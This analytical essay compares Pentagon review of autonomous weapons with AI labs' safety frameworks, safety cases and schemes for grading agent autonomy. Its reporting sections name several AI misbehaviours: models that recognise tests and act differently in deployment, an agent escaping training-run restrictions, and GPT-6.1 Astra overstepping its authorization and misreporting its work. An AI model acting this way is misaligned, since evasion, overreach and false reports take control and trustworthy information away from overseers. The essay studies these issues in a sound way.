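The Pentagon has recently used a narrower test for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule applies to ordinary safety reviews, not the senior review. It saves time, but someone has to show that a change creates new risk before the services can repeat the review that might have found it.

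### Moving the line

The people who write a trigger can also change it. The 2023 revision of the directive exempted from review defensive weapons placed far from whatever they defend. Breaking Defense argued that if the network goes down, such a weapon may still fire even though its remote supervisor can't see what it is doing or give it orders. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon fires by mistake, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. This reading is open to dispute, because the exemption covers only weapons designed to let an operator step in even after a failure.

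Horowitz told reporters that the revision made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, saw it as helping the military to develop such weapons. Both descriptions fit the text. The department wrote the trigger, applies it and can widen the exemptions again. The yearly reviews that Trump ordered in June will give it more chances to widen or narrow them. Recent policy has favored loosening. Liang reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints.

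AI companies are in the same position with their own thresholds. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise and added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

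Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained to *Time* why the company dropped its safety pledge. He saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead" (*Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026). The argument is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the world gets the same dangerous models from less careful companies. It is a serious argument, but any company in a race can make it at any time, and it is strongest when the pressure to release is greatest.

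*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, disputes that the company broke a binding promise. The policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, although the author concedes that readers could easily get a different impression. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

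OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on the grounds that its safeguards prevent less harm once an unprotected model is available. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

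These clauses leave the capability thresholds where they were and change what happens when a model crosses one. If three companies each promise to keep their safeguards as long as the others do, one company's decision to relax can release the other two, and all three will have followed their policies. The clauses could also help a cautious company, which has less to fear from strict safeguards if its rivals adopt them too. That works only if each company can tell what the others are doing, but most of what it knows about them comes from their own reports.

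Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and by July 8 the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still has the appendix on competitors. Frequent revision may mean that a company is fixing mistakes quickly, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promise applied when the company made a particular decision.

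### Gaming, ambiguity and drift

Gaming a trigger means deliberately avoiding review, so the best evidence of it is a record of what people knew. It looks like gaming if a weapons program learns that an autonomous mode would require review, then removes the mode from the paperwork but leaves it in the software. It also looks like gaming if an AI developer estimates its compute by two methods and reports only the lower figure. Without such records, outsiders usually see only the result, which an honest program or developer could also have produced.

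People can honestly disagree about whether an ambiguous trigger applies. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent after a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the "specific target group" that an officer selected. No one planned this ambiguity or gained from it. Honest readings of such cases should sometimes lead to review and sometimes not, so it would be suspicious if a service exempted every one of them.

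With drift, the rule and everyone's conduct stay the same, but the technology changes. The older autonomous weapons were mostly air defenses with a narrow job. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, observes that the newer ones run on software that people train rather than program. This software's behavior is hard to predict in conditions unlike its training, yet there are proposals to use it in cities and ground battles. An exemption that made sense for a ship's gun may therefore cover a much less predictable weapon.

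Reasoning at run time is also drift. Developers adopted it because it gave better answers, and there is no sign that they did so to stay under a compute threshold. But a company that notices it helps them stay under the threshold may later rely on it for that purpose, and drift then becomes gaming without any visible change in what the company does.

### What would make gaming harder

The most direct way to stop classification from depending on intent is to treat every weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous, whatever its users intend. Such a weapon would need senior review unless it fell under the exemptions for defensive weapons or for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. This would remove many arguments about intention, but it would also cover the Altius and many homing missiles. Three of the Pentagon's busiest officials would have to review weapons that soldiers have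 used under close control for years. To avoid review, some designers would probably remove functions that help a weapon when an enemy jams its radio link.

An easier step would be to have the department's working group check every exemption. The group now advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a service or agency asks. If there were 100 exemption records a year, it would read about two a week and could compare each with the maker's sales material. But the Pentagon would still be checking itself, and the group's members come from offices that want the weapons.

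Outside testers reduce a developer's control over how thoroughly its model's capabilities are tested. Anthropic's policy has a section on external review, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. External testing causes delay, few people are qualified to do it, and an unreleased model or its secrets could leak. Another option is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This gives the developer a reason to test more thoroughly, because testing is how it can avoid restrictions. Some harmless models will face restrictions until testing clears them.

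Boundaries are harder to fix, because a wide boundary covers things nobody worries about. A directive covering all software that influences the use of force might include mapping and weather programs. Bondar and Mande's narrower version covers only software that can itself select and engage targets, but it would miss a program that recommends targets to a hurried officer. For modified models, regulators could keep the one-third rule and add a short list of changes that always count, such as training a model for a new and dangerous use. Small companies would then need legal advice on changes they can now check with simple arithmetic.

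Freezing a review trigger would stop people from changing it to avoid review, but it would also prevent corrections when the trigger drifts from its purpose. It seems better to allow changes and require disclosure of each one. The Defense Department must notify Congress within 30 days after changing the autonomous weapons directive, and California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days after materially changing their safety frameworks. Requiring notice beforehand would give critics time to object but would delay urgent corrections.

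California's penalties for a company that breaks its own framework also make it legally safer for the company to promise less, because the company writes the framework.

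## What must a system prove to pass, and who decides?

A company that writes its own safety framework can protect itself by making big promises that are too vague to hold it to. The Pentagon's senior review is similarly loose, because its officials check a weapon against a list that contains no numbers and doesn't define its most important terms.

### What the three officials verify

The Department of Defense requires the officials to verify seven points before formal development and seven before fielding. The table pairs matching points. A point is *checkable* if a reviewer could settle it from the file, and a *judgment* if two careful reviewers could disagree after reading the file.

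| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding | Checkable or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Tests, training and doctrine have shown that it does | Judgment |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to limits that fit the commander's intentions, or else stops or asks | No separate item | Mostly checkable, once someone states the limits |
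| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item | Judgment |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place | Judgment, though a monitoring regime either exists or doesn't |
| Testing | Plans exist for testing to a "sufficient standard" | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly enough | Judgment, apart from the existence of the plans |
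| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can understand the controls | Partly checkable, by watching operators |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | The use of AI will be consistent with them | Judgment, apart from the existence of the plans |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete | Checkable |

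Only the legal review is a simple yes-or-no requirement, though lawyers make many judgments in conducting it. As written, the item requires only that the review be completed, not that it be favorable. A separate rule requires the military services to support only weapons that are consistent with the law.

The directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the phrase can cover both a ship's gun that may have eight seconds to stop a missile and a drone that may circle over a road for an hour. A stricter rule, such as requiring a person to approve every shot, would rule out the gun. But if officials disagree about whether a drone leaves its operator enough judgment, nothing in the directive shows who is right.

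Under the department's glossary, a weapon meets the requirement to minimize failures if unintended engagements are unlikely and limited enough to reach "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The risk need not be as low as possible. This is reasonable, since the risk would be lowest if the weapon never fired. But an unintended engagement can consist of "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The officials therefore have to decide what chance of unacceptable damage is acceptable, and they have no figure for either the chance or the damage.

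The testing requirement differs between the two stages. Before development, the test plans must aim for a standard that fits the possible consequences, so a weapon that could hit a crowd needs more testing than one that could hit an empty boat. Before fielding, officials verify that the tests "assess" performance and reliability. Under a literal reading, a weapon could meet this requirement even if thorough tests found it unreliable. The directive's general policy partly fills this gap by requiring testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. Officials would presumably refuse a weapon with bad results, but they would have to judge for themselves which results were bad enough to refuse it.

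The department did plan to set numerical thresholds. Paragraph 2.3.b makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. This task is listed among research priorities, next to new testing methods, which suggests that the thresholds had not yet been worked out in 2023. The directive contains no thresholds, and it doesn't require the under secretary to publish them or the reviewing officials to apply them. Even if thresholds existed, a weapon could pass senior review without meeting them.

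The same under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, the testable requirements are supposed to come from the department's ethics principles, which include being "reliable" and "governable". It is harder to write tests for these principles than for a physical part such as a fuze.

### What a number would demand

Suppose the department required that fewer than 1% of a weapon's attacks hit something the operator did not intend to hit. How many trials would it take to show that a weapon met this requirement?

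If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, so if the weapon later made 10,000 attacks, nearly 100 wrong ones would still be consistent with a perfect test record. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million. Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight-hour would take 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

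One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

Good weapons would often fail such a test too. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the rule allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. To pass reliably, a program would need either a weapon far better than the limit or many more trials. If each trial used $50,000 worth of drone, target and range time, 300 trials would cost $15 million and 3,000 would cost $150 million.

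The formula counts only trials and ignores other evidence, such as simulations and years of data on the same seeker in an older missile. Someone has to judge how much that evidence is worth, so a numerical threshold would not remove judgment from the review.

### Trials against an enemy that learns

The 3/n bound also assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the conditions the weapon will meet in use. Three hundred runs at one desert range, with the same six vehicles in the same weather, are much weaker evidence than 300 independent trials. Testers can partly fix this by varying the targets and the weather, but they can't control what the enemy will do.

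Suppose a drone attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 ordinary attacks, but a sheet of heated foil makes it attack whatever lies underneath about half the time. Its designers don't know this, and nobody brings foil to the test range. The drone has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it does, the testers correctly conclude that its failure rate is below 1% in conditions like those at the range. A few weeks into a war, an enemy soldier discovers what the foil does. Soon the enemy has put foil on every empty shed near the front, and the drone's failure rate is close to 50%.

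The Department of Defense requires tests to show that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A program can hire a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy and looks for ways to fool the weapon. But a red team learns between trials, so the 200th trial is not a repeat of the first, and the formula no longer applies. A clean result shows only how the weapon did against those people in the weeks they had. An army at war has more people, more time and far more reason to look for tricks.

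The item on reprogramming partly addresses this. If engineers can correct the drone's software within days, the foil works only for a while. But the corrected drone runs different software, so strictly speaking its count of clean trials goes back to zero. The department requires tests after changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features, using simulation where feasible. These tests cost much less than another 300 flights but provide weaker evidence.

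AI developers can run far more trials, since a model can take 30,000 automated tests overnight. If all are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01%. But if customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, that bound still allows 1,000 failures daily. Users who want to get around the safeguards also adapt, as an enemy does. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and has since left the company, described a scenario in which models recognize an alignment test, aim for a good score and then behave quite differently in real use. If that happened, more trials of the same kind would lower the bound without making it any more relevant to real use.

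### Acceptance criteria for AI models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It comes closer than the directive to requiring explicit acceptance criteria. A company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company should not go ahead. But each company sets its own tiers, and the code sets no common limit.

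OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public document for the EU code and California's law. It mainly covers models OpenAI has released, plus some internal use where a model might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, it said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. An EU official who wants to know what OpenAI considers acceptable will therefore largely find the company's own earlier standard.

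Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. With the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The wording is still close to the Pentagon's, since "minimize" suggests the lowest possible risk and "sufficiently" allows a higher one. The same update requires that a risk be "measurable" before OpenAI tracks it, but this applies to the danger and doesn't define when the safeguards are good enough.

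Other companies take a similar approach to OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when twelve companies had such policies, describes their shared purpose as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

### Safety cases

A safety case can make a decision about acceptable risk easier to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, and the paper argues that AI developers should rethink the foundations of theirs.

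An invented example shows how one works. The top claim is that a model won't do harm outside its developer's computers during a training run. Three smaller claims support it:

- The model has no route to the internet. A red team spent two weeks looking for one and failed.
- If the model found a route anyway, a monitor would notice. In tests, the monitor caught 98 of 100 planted escapes.
- Someone would stop the run in time. In drills, the staff on duty took ten minutes.

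A reviewer can now challenge each claim separately, starting with whether the planted escapes resemble anything a capable model would try. Even if they do, with 2 misses in 100 the true miss rate could be about 6%. Staff may also perform better in drills than in real incidents. On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A delay like that would be strong evidence against the third claim.

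*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published eight days after the incident, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

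卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training. A safety case should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it.

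That last rule resembles the Pentagon's requirement for a new review when expected countermeasures change. The dissent report has no counterpart in the directive, which assigns nobody to argue against a weapon.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They call for thresholds that would block a training run if the model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

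Reviewers can use a safety case to find the weak points in an argument, but it does not set a limit on how much weakness is acceptable. "Acceptably safe" leaves that limit undefined, as "acceptable levels" does in the directive.

### The model that didn't meet the bar

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a rare public case of a developer refusing to release one of its own models. Mint reported that in internal tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

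According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the report did not name them. One possible standard is that a new model must be at least as safe as the last one. This would not require an absolute figure for acceptable risk, but it relies on the last model having been safe enough.

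OpenAI probably doesn't apply it as a strict rule. OpenAI released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had itself done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK supply-chain tests, which ran without OpenAI's cyber filters. OpenAI may not have had the figures at the time.

The shelved model was also better in that it was less prone to "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior, since a model that keeps going does more of what the user wants but may also do more of what the user never asked for. A rule that judged models by a single task performance score would have favored release.

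OpenAI's refusal to release the model disrupted its own plans. It came the day before the company's developer conference, and both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, were due to get the model. This is evidence that a vague standard, applied by the people who built the system, can still stop a release. But it is one case, from a month in which OpenAI had also paused training after a security incident. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release in a month without such an incident. The refusal may also be temporary, since OpenAI describes holding back models like this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

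### Should the standard be a number?

People who defend open-ended criteria can point out that nobody has a valid number to use. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested locating the thresholds by combining other evaluations with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better.

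OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. Because perplexity measures ability, it could show that a review is due, but not that the safeguards work. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, but there is no agreed scale for that.

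The other argument against fixed numbers is that people game them. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. But if the program can make some trivial change after each failure and restart the series, it has about a 40% chance of completing a series without a failure within ten attempts. The program can also choose easy targets. And a failure rate treats all failures alike, so a weapon that occasionally hits ambulances would look as good as one that hits empty trucks equally often.

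These are good arguments against using one number for every system as the only condition for passing. They aren't reasons to let reviewers see a particular system's results before stating their standard for it. For the drone, the officials could write down that they expect 300 trials, 100 of them against a red team that may change its tactics, with no more than one wrong target and no attack on a marked medical vehicle. They could require the program to report every series of trials it started, which would remove the benefit of restarting. If the drone fell short, they could still approve it, but they would have to record why.

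The standard could stay secret, since publishing it might help an enemy find weaknesses. The officials who approve the fielding would still have to consider what their colleagues had asked for before development. This would give them less freedom, and sometimes the tests requested would turn out to be the wrong ones.

AI companies seem to be moving partway in this direction. OpenAI has argued that international standards could create shared definitions of "high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigor of safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Agreeing on what counts as good evidence is easier than agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and it would at least let two reviewers argue about the same facts.

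### Officials who review their own department's weapons

If the criteria are loose, a lot depends on who applies them. The Pentagon's three officials don't run the programs they review; the military services or agencies do. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions, also evaluates whether the programs the office oversees have met the testing standards. Pentagon insiders know about secret weapons and enemy tactics that an outside panel might never hear about.

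The officials who decide all work for the department that wants the weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the testing standards, evaluates the tests done during development, and votes on whether the weapon may enter formal development. The working group that advises the officials has no outside members.

The defense secretary's priorities matter too. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that the national security risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. An official who refuses a weapon because its testing falls short of a "sufficient standard", which is undefined, would have to defend that judgment to him.

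The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on some of the department's AI projects on October 14, 2026. It surveyed 10 officials working on 10 of the more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets of "responsible AI" in the department's 2021 memo. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

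The GAO was not evaluating the senior review, and NPR's account doesn't mention whether any of the 10 projects needed it. Some were at an early stage, and some were not weapons. Ten projects are also too few to show much about the rest. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about an eighth to nearly three-quarters.

Still, the answers bear on two of the things senior officials must verify before fielding: that a monitoring regime is in place, and that the use of AI fits the department's ethics principles, from which the tenets evolved. If project staff don't know whether there will be monitoring, an official reviewing the project would have little to verify.

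The department is also short of people who could help. It authorized its Responsible AI Division to hire 10 people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the others. The GAO recommended that the department deal with the understaffing and clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees this work. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22.

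### Laboratories and the outsiders they let in

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The newer veto over training runs is stronger because one person can stop a run, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to build the model.

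Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary as it went "from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A second layer is useful even when the pilot or safety chief is conscientious.

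In 2026, Illinois lawmakers included outside audits in Senate Bill 315. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

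On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the needs of each assessment.

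Apollo's agreement shows what this kind of review can and can't do. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

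These claims depend on one another. If Apollo looked at 10,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no subversion, the 3/n bound would put the rate below 0.03%, but only for subversion the team could recognize. If the fourth claim is false, the evidence for the third is much weaker.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

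Readers of Apollo's reports will learn more about OpenAI's models than the public learns about any weapon in senior review. But Apollo only assesses and reports, and OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to train or release a model.

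## Would a trigger based on autonomy work for frontier AI?

The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* comes close to proposing the Pentagon's directive as a model for AI. It argues that governing AI takes no new philosophy, because the Defense Department already has demanding standards for autonomous systems in Directive 3000.09. But the article is about frontier models that the military might use for targeting. Nobody seems to have proposed the directive as a model for reviewing frontier AI in general, so the comparison made here is probably new and untested by critics.

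Several researchers have proposed a related idea, governing AI agents by how much they do without a person. An agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a way to run code.

### Grading agents by how much they do alone

Engineers have graded machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for people who audit AI systems, has four levels of autonomy, and at the lowest the software can't start any further action until a user confirms it.

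*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that researchers generally see autonomy in weapons as a spectrum and have no agreed standard for calling a weapon fully autonomous. The Pentagon's directive turns that spectrum into a yes-or-no question. Anyone who writes a trigger for AI agents also has to choose a cutoff and justify it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, rank AI agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's answer. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. The researchers oppose building anything above a point near the top of this scale.

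They compared these levels against 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and equity. Some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, can grow with autonomy, but the risks to safety, privacy and security grow too. Below the top level, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block its contact with outsiders, for example. At the top level, an agent writes its own code and could cause a breach that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this risk and recommend semi-autonomous agents that people still partly control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also from 2025, takes the same position.

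Mitchell and colleagues base their case on an analysis of product descriptions and earlier research, not a count of accidents. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people caught the error by cross-checking other warning systems. An advocate of autonomy could answer with cases in which the person made the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this view, along with the argument that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change. They reply that people should keep some control even then.

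Mitchell and colleagues' definition is a bigger problem. In their text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table requires only that the model create and run new code, which ordinary coding assistants routinely do. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of rival scales, repeats the claim that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. An agent that can't write code but has access to a bank account falls below the top level, although Mitchell and colleagues point out that it could drain the account.

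*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can read the log and press an emergency off switch.

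Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. On this view, an agent's autonomy looks more like a weapon's, since a reviewer could determine much of it from the design.

They propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, and the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. The Pentagon similarly requires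 a new review when an approved weapon changes substantially.

To find an agent's autonomy level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add a little more human help each round until it succeeded. Suppose the target is 80%, and an agent that never asks permission completes 40% of the tasks alone and damages files in the rest. It might need a close human collaborator to reach 80%, so the testers would rate its autonomy as low. That rating would hide the fact that the agent acts without asking, which a safety reviewer would want to know.

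In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes regulating how long an agent may act on its own. Osogami argues that training compute is an inadequate measure of agents that get much of their skill from reasoning at run time. Run-time compute is also a flawed measure, because many copies can work on a task in parallel and one run can reuse the results of another.

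Osogami's basic rule is that if experience shows that all sequences of, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators can allow 100 before a person has to step in. A developer would file a list of the actions its agent may take, the limit on consecutive actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami would still use training compute as one part of a wider set of rules.

However, the evidence would be limited because testers could try only a tiny sample of an agent's possible action sequences. An agent with 50 possible actions has about 10^17 possible sequences of ten. The count also depends on what an action is, since a single command can start a program that does a thousand things. Osogami leaves open which actions to count and has no solution for agents that happen to work together without coordinating. He accepts that his rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says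 this is intentional.

None of these scales directly measures how much damage an agent could do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside the agent's effect on its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of things it can do. An AI that carries out trades worth millions poses very different risks from one that only recommends trades. The same model can do either, depending on its tools, so rules that ignore the difference would burden harmless systems and leave dangerous ones with weak safeguards.

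Their scale for effects distinguishes simulated environments, environments where people carry out the AI's suggestions, and physical environments. An agent that changes live websites by itself fits none of these neatly, because its effects are real but it neither handles objects nor works through a person.

### Where AI models differ from weapons

The Pentagon both buys and regulates its weapons. A military service that skips the senior review disobeys its own superiors, who also control its money. But the Pentagon has this power only within its own department. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, or law enforcement and border control.

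AI developers are private companies, and the US government mostly has to ask for their cooperation. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), agencies will get access to frontier models up to 30 days before release, but only from companies that opt in.

This difference greatly affects who can refuse a system, but has very little bearing on what should trigger a review. Lawmakers could add an autonomy trigger to a law such as the EU's AI Act, and the Pentagon could apply one to the models it buys. Congress has already told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will make policy on evaluating AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

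Engineers design a weapon to choose its own targets, while AI developers discover some of a model's abilities after training. This difference matters less for autonomy than for skills such as hacking, because developers and customers decide which accounts, tools and networks an agent can use. A reviewer can read those permissions without running any tests. The difference matters much more if a model is skilled enough to get around its permissions.

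The most important difference is that a weapon has a narrow job, while one AI model can write poetry, answer customers and manage servers, and a customer can connect it to new tools long after its release. Under the directive, the service that owns a weapon knows when it changes the weapon, but an AI developer may not know which tools its customers have connected.

If 5,000 companies each linked the same model to their own systems, reviewing every combination for 40 hours would take 200,000 hours, a year's work for more than 100 full-time reviewers. Certifying a few standard sets of tools would reduce the work, but some customers would need tools outside those sets. Either way, reviewers would have to assess the model together with its tools and environment, so a single approval of the model couldn't cover every use.

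### A trigger in one sentence

A trigger modeled on the directive might read: *an AI system needs review if it can take consequential actions on live systems without a person's approval of each action.*

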